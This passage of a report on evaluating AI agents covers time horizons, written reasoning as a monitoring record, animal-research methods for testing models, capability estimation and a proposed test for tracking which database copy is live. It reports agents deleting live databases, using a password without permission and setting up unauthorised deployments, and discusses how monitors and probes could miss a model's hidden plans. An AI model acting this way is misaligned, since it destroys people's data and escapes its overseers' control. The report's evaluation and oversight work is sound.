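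A long project also may not require a long time horizon. METR points out that solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or agents could share the work. Sending deceptive messages to thousands of people can be divided in the same way. Even a project whose steps must be done in order may be easier in parts, as Zhao's experiment suggests, provided that someone or something can check the result of each part.

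Unreliability also matters less to someone who can keep trying. If an agent succeeds at a harmful task 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰). Such an agent would be too unreliable to do a business's accounts, but it might be good enough for an attacker. However, GPT-5 failed every time on a third of the tasks near its time horizon, so repetition wouldn't have helped there. Each failed attempt also gives someone another chance to notice.

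The second argument is most convincing when it concerns a specific project and assumes the agent has its usual help. In METR's catalogue, for example, some incidents approached the severity needed to set up a small unauthorised deployment of an agent, but keeping it running against a determined effort to shut it down appeared to be well beyond what the agents had shown they could do. This conclusion takes account of an opponent, which a time horizon does not. However, the assessment dates from February and March 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and such conclusions can become outdated within months as models improve. Claude's port of Bun, even though an engineer supervised it, already makes it hard to assume that agents generally can't finish long projects.

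### Written reasoning as a record

How a gap closes affects how easily people can see what an agent is doing. When a model needs written reasoning to do a task, the text has to contain the information the task requires. To follow the ball through 16 swaps, for example, GPT-6 Sol has to write down the ball's position or something equivalent. Such text is therefore better evidence than a confession written afterwards. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep the information needed to investigate incidents and notes that written reasoning can help identify their causes. If Crane had published the agent's reasoning from just before the deletion, it might have shown whether the agent considered the limit on its authority.

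When agents use tools and notes, they also leave records in logged commands and saved files. None of the agents in METR's catalogue had effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But monitoring works only if someone checks the records, and OpenAI's models left their notes on a message board for weeks before anyone at the company noticed.

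The record includes only what the model needs to write down. A model that can plan a rhyme without writing the plan down can plan other short things the same way, and models may be able to do more without writing it down as they improve. The text can also become harder to read, as it did in the games where GPT-6 Astra used its own shorthand.

A change of architecture could remove the written record of a model's steps for tasks that now require it. The recurrent model that Ye and colleagues built answers with a single token, without writing down the ball's position. Claude Opus 5.5 writes about 1,000 tokens for a much shorter game than the recurrent model can handle. Each token takes time and costs money, so developers have a commercial reason to prefer models that don't write out their steps.

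The experimenters could find the ball's position with a probe, so the internal state isn't completely hidden. But they had access to the whole network and knew what to look for. Someone monitoring an agent in a company's systems may have neither advantage, and a probe trained to detect one thing won't reveal a plan that nobody thought to look for. METR's low-risk judgement of November 2025 depended partly on the model's architecture not having changed in important ways. A recurrent agent would not meet that condition, even if it scored no higher on any test.

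## How capability evaluations should be designed

A capability evaluation is a test meant to show what an AI system can do, often to inform a decision about its release or use. METR relied partly on such tests when it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be low-risk. A misleading score could lead a company to give an agent work it can't do safely, or to withhold work it could do well. Animal researchers have dealt with misleading scores since Clever Hans. *Position* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) draws on that experience to propose five principles for testing language models.

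### Five principles from animal research

The first principle is to design control conditions adversarially, which means researchers should look for other explanations of their own results and test them. Farrer did this when he left out the sample picture and found that his chimpanzees still chose correctly.

Researchers should also vary the materials. In 2000 Brannon and Terrace tested whether macaques could judge how many shapes a picture contained. Four shapes usually cover more area than two, so a monkey could succeed by comparing areas. Making the total area equal removed that cue but made the shapes smaller in pictures that had more of them, so a monkey could judge by size instead. Brannon and Terrace therefore used seven sets of pictures, each meant to rule out a different way of succeeding without a sense of number.

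The size of the training set can matter too. In a 2008 study by Bodily and colleagues, pigeons doing a matching task memorised the answers when there were only a few pictures, such as 24, but used a general rule with larger sets of up to 768. A model trained on a small public benchmark may also memorise the answers.

The third principle is to study failures instead of only counting them. Rane and colleagues would rather know which situations a model reasons logically in, and what they have in common, than whether it "can" reason logically. The pattern of errors may also reveal their cause, as it did when GPT-3.5 kept getting the fourth digit of its sums wrong.

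The fourth is to keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about mechanism. Adult meerkats give young pups injured prey to practise on, and do so less as the pups grow up. This works as teaching whether or not the adults represent what a pup knows. Researchers call it "functional" teaching to leave open whether they do, and a tester could likewise call a language model's ability "functional" when the model passes a test by unknown means.

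A test should suit its subject. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) compare crows with octopuses and their relatives. A highly social bird and a mostly solitary sea animal need different information to survive, so a test designed for one may be unfair to the other. Rane and colleagues apply this principle to physical reasoning, where they think lacking a body puts language models at a disadvantage. But if a company wants an agent to control a robot, the tester needs to measure the agent's physical reasoning. A better rule is to remove only the obstacles that the agent won't face in use.

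### Learning an order from feedback

Rane and colleagues illustrated the principles with transitive inference, which means working out how two things are related from their relations to others. Someone who knows that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C can infer that A is bigger than C. Pigeons, rats, monkeys and members of the crow family can do something similar without words. In the usual test, an experimenter trains the animal on neighbouring pairs from a hidden order (A and B, B and C, and so on up to F and G) and always rewards it for choosing the earlier item. The animal then chooses between two items it has never seen together, such as B and F. Each was right in one of its training pairs and wrong in the other, so the animal can't succeed just by choosing the one that was right more often.

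The case study in *Position* gave GPT-4o several versions of the problem.

| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Short sequence stated in the question | 100% |
| Seven animals, ordered from largest to smallest | 97% |
| Seven random strings of characters | 92% |
| Seven animals, with the order of size reversed | 78% |
| Seven words, order learned from feedback | 40% |

The last version copied the animal test. GPT-4o chose between neighbouring words 60 times, and after each choice the experimenters told it whether it was right. It learned each pair within three to five trials but scored 40% on new pairs, about what guessing would give.

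Rane and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o had no general ability for transitive inference. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because the feedback never stated that the words formed an order. The model may have treated the six pairs as six unrelated facts. A further control could add to the prompt that the words had a hidden order and change nothing else. If the model's score rose, it could make the inference but hadn't recognised that the task called for one.

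The comparison with animals was also uneven. An animal's brain changes as it learns the pairs, while GPT-4o's weights stayed fixed and it had only the record of earlier trials in its input. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) describes a small transformer whose weights did change during training on neighbouring pairs. The model did better than chance on all the other pairs, and best when the two items were farthest apart in the order, as animals usually do. A transformer can therefore learn an order from pairs when training changes its weights.

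*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on a different version of the task, using 22 open models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The models read ten statements about the heights of 11 people, in random order, and then compared two of the people. They also answered questions about facts from training, such as which of two countries has more people. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with the distance between two items when the order was familiar from training and fell with distance when the order was new. Forty people showed the same pattern in a similar experiment.

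Russin and colleagues attribute this to two methods. For a familiar order, a model or person compares two stored ranks, which is easier when the ranks are far apart. For a new order, they have to link the statements one by one, and each link is another chance to make a mistake. Written reasoning improved the models' results on new orders, and 18 of 19 models needed more of it as the distance between items increased. As far as the researchers know, no animal has done worse at greater distances, so there is no evidence that animals use the step-by-step method. An animal and a model could get the same total score by different methods, and only the pattern of errors would reveal the difference.

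GPT-4o had done better on items farther apart in the order, even when the items were random strings. Most of these models showed the opposite pattern with new names. The order of the statements may explain the difference. If a prompt lists the items from largest to smallest, a model can succeed by checking which one comes first, and this is easiest when the items are far apart. Russin and colleagues removed that shortcut by shuffling the statements.

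Russin and colleagues also tested what happens when a new order contradicts what a model already knows, for example by stating that trucks are larger than windmills. In 81 of 110 combinations of model and subject, models answering directly did better when the statements agreed with the facts than when they reversed them. Written reasoning improved the results for reversed orders in 98 of the 110. Tests of reasoning should therefore use invented names, since familiar ones can raise or lower the score. These results don't show whether current models would pass the version GPT-4o failed, because Russin and colleagues stated the relations instead of teaching them through feedback.

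### Estimating a capability from scores

A total score depends on the test as well as the system. *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that finds a reward in 50 of 100 trials. If the tester added 1,000 trials with the reward right in front of the agent, and it passed them all, its score would rise to 95% even though it was no better at finding rewards.

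They proposed capability-oriented evaluation as an alternative. The tester rates how much each task demands, such as how far away the reward is, and estimates the level of demand the system can meet. A common formula for the chance of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*c* − *d*))

where *c* is the system's capability and *d* is the task's demand, measured on the same scale. This is a logistic curve. It gives 50% when capability equals demand and approaches 100% or 0% as the difference grows. A system with a capability of 3 would get these results:

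| Demand | *c* − *d* | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | −2 | 12% |

A system with a capability of 3 would average 50% on a test with equal numbers of tasks at demands of 1, 3 and 5. If 80% of the tasks had a demand of 1 and the rest were split equally between 3 and 5, its average would rise to about 77%, but its capability would still be 3.

In practice the tester knows the results and has to infer the capability from them. Suppose a system passes tasks with demands of 1 and 3 but fails one with a demand of 5. The probability of exactly these results is 39% if its capability is 3, 51% if it is 4 and 43% if it is 5. The best estimate is therefore about 4, though three tasks leave a lot of uncertainty. With a capability of 4, the system should have about a 27% chance of passing a new task with a demand of 5. If many such predictions are wrong, the tester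 has probably rated the demands badly or left one out.

Most tasks require several capabilities at once. An agent looking for a hidden ball has to represent the ball as still there and get to it. If it has a 50% chance of keeping track of the ball and an 88% chance of managing the route, it will succeed about 44% of the time (0.5 × 0.88). The Animal-AI tests lacked a control in which the ball stays visible. In that control, the agent would succeed 88% of the time, so the tester could tell that hiding the ball caused the drop to 44%.

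Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, tested whether this kind of inference works. Half of the team invented 30 simulated agents with known strengths and weaknesses and generated their results on a large set of object-permanence tests. The other half tried to infer the agents' abilities from the results alone. They described about 75% of the agents correctly, and their estimates predicted success on unseen tasks better than an average score did.

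The statistical method failed to identify the "fraudsters", agents that used a rule such as going to where the reward was last visible. It also misjudged an agent that had object permanence only in tasks with cups, because the model didn't include task type. A statistical model can separate two explanations only if the tests include cases where the explanations predict different results and the model uses that difference. The method therefore still needs good controls. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) similarly argues that estimating a capability is harder than averaging scores because the tester must understand how task demands affect performance.

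Rating the demands of thousands of questions by hand would take too long. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, had a language model do it using written descriptions of each level of demand. It rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, including logical reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. The researchers then used results from 15 models to estimate each model's abilities and predict which new questions it would get right. Their predictions were better than those of rival methods, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks.

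They also rated features that affect a score but not the ability a question requires. One is how common the question is, since a model may have memorised a common one. The others are how easily the model could guess the answer and how much work the question involves, since a small error anywhere in a long list of easy sums can spoil the answer. Many benchmarks did not measure what their designers intended, because they lacked questions at some levels of difficulty or also required other abilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) notes that the questions are all text, so the ratings don't yet cover tracking objects in video or acting on the results of earlier actions.

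### What current tests cover

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a broader framework from Google DeepMind, divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generating outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. The paper proposes testing an AI system on each faculty with private, independently checked tasks, giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, and reporting what percentage of them the system beats. It shows results only for hypothetical systems, so it doesn't yet show where current models are weak.

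A percentile shows how a system compares with people, but not whether it is reliable enough for a particular job. The DeepMind team also recommends testing a system together with its built-in tools, because people will use it that way and developers often don't disclose its components. They admit that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. Testing the whole system is right for deciding whether to release it, but evaluators should also test it with each tool switched off, which often doesn't require knowing how the system works inside.

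Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, converted 258 existing experiments on people, from 100 papers, into a standard format and gave them to 50 language models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Most of the experiments are about common sense, including physical events, causes and other people's intentions. Many have no correct answer, so the score measures how closely a model's average answers follow people's, with 1 as a perfect match. The best models scored 0.59 on text, 0.58 on images and 0.43 on video. Comparing one half of the human participants with the other gave scores between 0.92 and 0.95.

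Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model Wu and colleagues studied most closely, matched people least well on physical reasoning, with averages of 0.33 for images and 0.24 for video. This fits the difficulties with video in the shell game, but a poor match doesn't necessarily show a lack of ability, because a model that judged a collision more accurately than people would also match them poorly. The researchers doubt that this explains their results. On the 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Eleven experiments are too few to rule this explanation out for the other 247. The format also can't yet handle tasks in which the subject's earlier choices affect what it sees, such as searching for a hidden object or exploring a maze.

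The tests that developers publish with their models have different gaps. Mineault and colleagues looked at 37 benchmarks in the launch documents for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. They used an existing scheme that sorts cognitive functions into three groups: those AI has largely mastered, those with partial progress and those researchers have rarely explored. They had GPT-5.2 label each benchmark with the functions it tests, and repeated this 50 times to check whether the labels were stable. Nearly all the benchmarks tested only functions in the first two groups. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, which requires a model to discover unfamiliar rules, and τ²-bench, which requires it to cooperate with customers.

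The survey is limited evidence that developers neglect the capacities animal researchers study, because the scheme counts planning, working memory and spatial mapping as areas of partial progress. But the rarely explored group does include inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a practised or tempting response. Infants need it to avoid the A-not-B error, and agents may need it to stop when a task runs into a limit. The survey also covers only published tests from late 2025, and a label such as "planning" doesn't show whether a benchmark had the controls needed to measure planning.

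### A test for an agent that tracks a hidden state

An agent that deletes old copies of a company's databases has to know which copy is live, meaning in use by customers. This can change while the agent is busy with something else, and Grigorev's agent destroyed a live platform after such a change. The following test uses dummy data to measure whether an agent can keep track of which copy is live.

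Each game has three copies with invented names, Dov, Mip and Tal. The agent learns at the start that Dov is live. It then does unrelated work, occasionally receiving a message that two copies have swapped roles. At the end, it must name the live copy or, in some games, delete the two that aren't live. An agent that names the live copy correctly in one game but deletes it in another has the information but isn't using it when it deletes.

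The tester should run the games in three ways and report a separate score for each. In the first, the agent answers directly. In the second, it can reason in writing up to a fixed number of tokens. In the third, it can also save notes and run programs. GPT-6 Sol guesses in the shell game when it answers directly but succeeds when it reasons in writing, and averaging the three scores would hide that difference.

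In another version, the agent can run a command that shows which copy is live. Success shows that the agent checks, but not whether it can keep track of the live copy without checking. The company should still want a high score on this version, because checking is safer in real work and the PocketOS agent apparently guessed when it could have checked. The scores on the other versions show what would happen if the command stopped working or gave an outdated answer.

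**Longer games.** If the agent has practised with up to eight exchanges, the test should include games with 16 and 32. A drop in performance could come from the extra exchanges or just from the longer record, which caused much of the drop in Zhao's experiment. To separate these causes, the tester can add irrelevant messages to an eight-exchange game until it is as long as one with 32. The tester should also vary the number of copies separately from the number of exchanges. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) does something similar with transitive inference, varying the number of steps in a chain independently of the number of branches.

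**Removing the cues.** The live copy might be identifiable because it is larger than the others, has a more recent date or comes first in the list. The tester should randomise all of these and make each copy the right answer equally often, whatever the starting state. Some games should then leave out the messages about exchanges, much as Pfungst used questioners who didn't know the answer. In those games, the agent should be right about a third of the time. It would get 40 or more out of 90 right by luck only about 2% of the time, so a score that high would suggest something else is giving away the answer.

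Evaluations should test whether an agent can transfer a skill to a new version of the same problem without practice on that version. For example, one version might involve three patients exchanging beds, and another might involve three icons changing places in a series of screenshots. Gemma 3 4B learned the shell game in text but stayed near chance when the game used pictures, a failure that a text-only test would have missed.

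In some sequences, a wrong answer can suggest which error the agent made. Suppose Dov is live, then Dov and Mip exchange roles, and then Mip and Tal do. The right answer is Tal. An agent that missed the second exchange would answer Mip, and one that never updated its record would answer Dov. Any single answer could be a guess, but a strong preference for the starting state over many games would suggest that the agent isn't updating, as with GPT-5.2 and the turned objects.

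The table shows how a tester might interpret the main results.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Near 33% directly, high with written reasoning | The agent can track the state only by writing it down |
| Falls equally with more exchanges and with irrelevant messages | The length of the record is the problem |
| High with text, low with screenshots | The agent misreads the pictures or can't combine reading with tracking |
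| Names the live copy correctly, then deletes it | The agent doesn't use what it knows |
| High without the messages | Another cue reveals the answer |

To estimate a capability from these scores, the tester has to allow for guessing. With three choices, the chance of success becomes 1/3 + 2/3 × the logistic value. An agent with a capability of 3 facing a demand of 5 would score 41% instead of 12%. Most of that 41% comes from lucky guesses, though it may look like partial success.

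### Objections

Rane and colleagues argue that methods from animal research can be used on language models, because researchers already use the same basic methods to study very different animal minds. They are responding to people who think the methods won't be useful because models have read vast amounts of text and depend on language in a way that no animal does. Their argument holds for methods such as control conditions, which work as well on a program as on a horse. It doesn't justify applying findings about animals to models, so a result about ravens is no evidence about GPT-6.

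Models are better test subjects than animals in one respect, because a tester can start the same model afresh thousands of times and change one detail each time.

Cost is a more practical objection. Burden and colleagues say the hardest parts of their method are getting detailed knowledge of the task and designing a good set of tests, both of which can be expensive. Some of this work is getting cheaper. Wu and colleagues converted each experiment in about an hour, with an AI agent doing much of the work and a researcher checking it. A program could generate the database games, so a thousand more would take little besides computing time. It is much harder to reduce the cost of representative human samples and tests on real robots. A company deciding whether to let an agent delete files doesn't need the human sample, because the decision depends on the agent's error rate rather than on how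 it ranks among people.

**Public tests also lose value.** Given only the materials, Gemini 3.1 Pro could name the source paper for 29 of the 175 experiments in CogGym. Wu and colleagues found no significant link between how well models recalled a title and how closely they matched the human answers. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model may have learned from a paper without recalling its title.

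Keeping the questions private, as the DeepMind team recommends, prevents a model from memorising them. But a developer can still train on similar questions, which can raise a score without fixing the underlying failure, as happened with V-JEPA 2. A tester should therefore keep the transfer settings and the longest games private, and replace them once developers have seen them. Outsiders can't check a private test for hidden cues, so an independent auditor needs access to it.

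The strongest objection is that such tests may have little to do with real harm. An agent could track 32 exchanges perfectly and still use a password it had no permission to use. The database test measures what an agent can do, but several of the worst incidents also depended on what the agent was inclined to do. The DeepMind team says cognitive tests can't replace testing a system on the work it will actually do. A company should also run agents in a copy of its own systems, with realistic obstacles and limits, and see whether the tracking scores predict which agents cause damage there. If they don't, the tracking test shouldn't influence the decision.

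An agent that makes no mistakes in 90 games could still have a true error rate of about 3%, since an agent with that rate would have roughly a 6% chance of a perfect run. At that rate, an agent making 100 deletions a month would destroy about three live databases each month. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 games without a mistake, and those games would have to resemble the real work. For actions that nobody can undo, withholding permission or requiring a person's approval is usually easier than proving that an agent is reliable enough.
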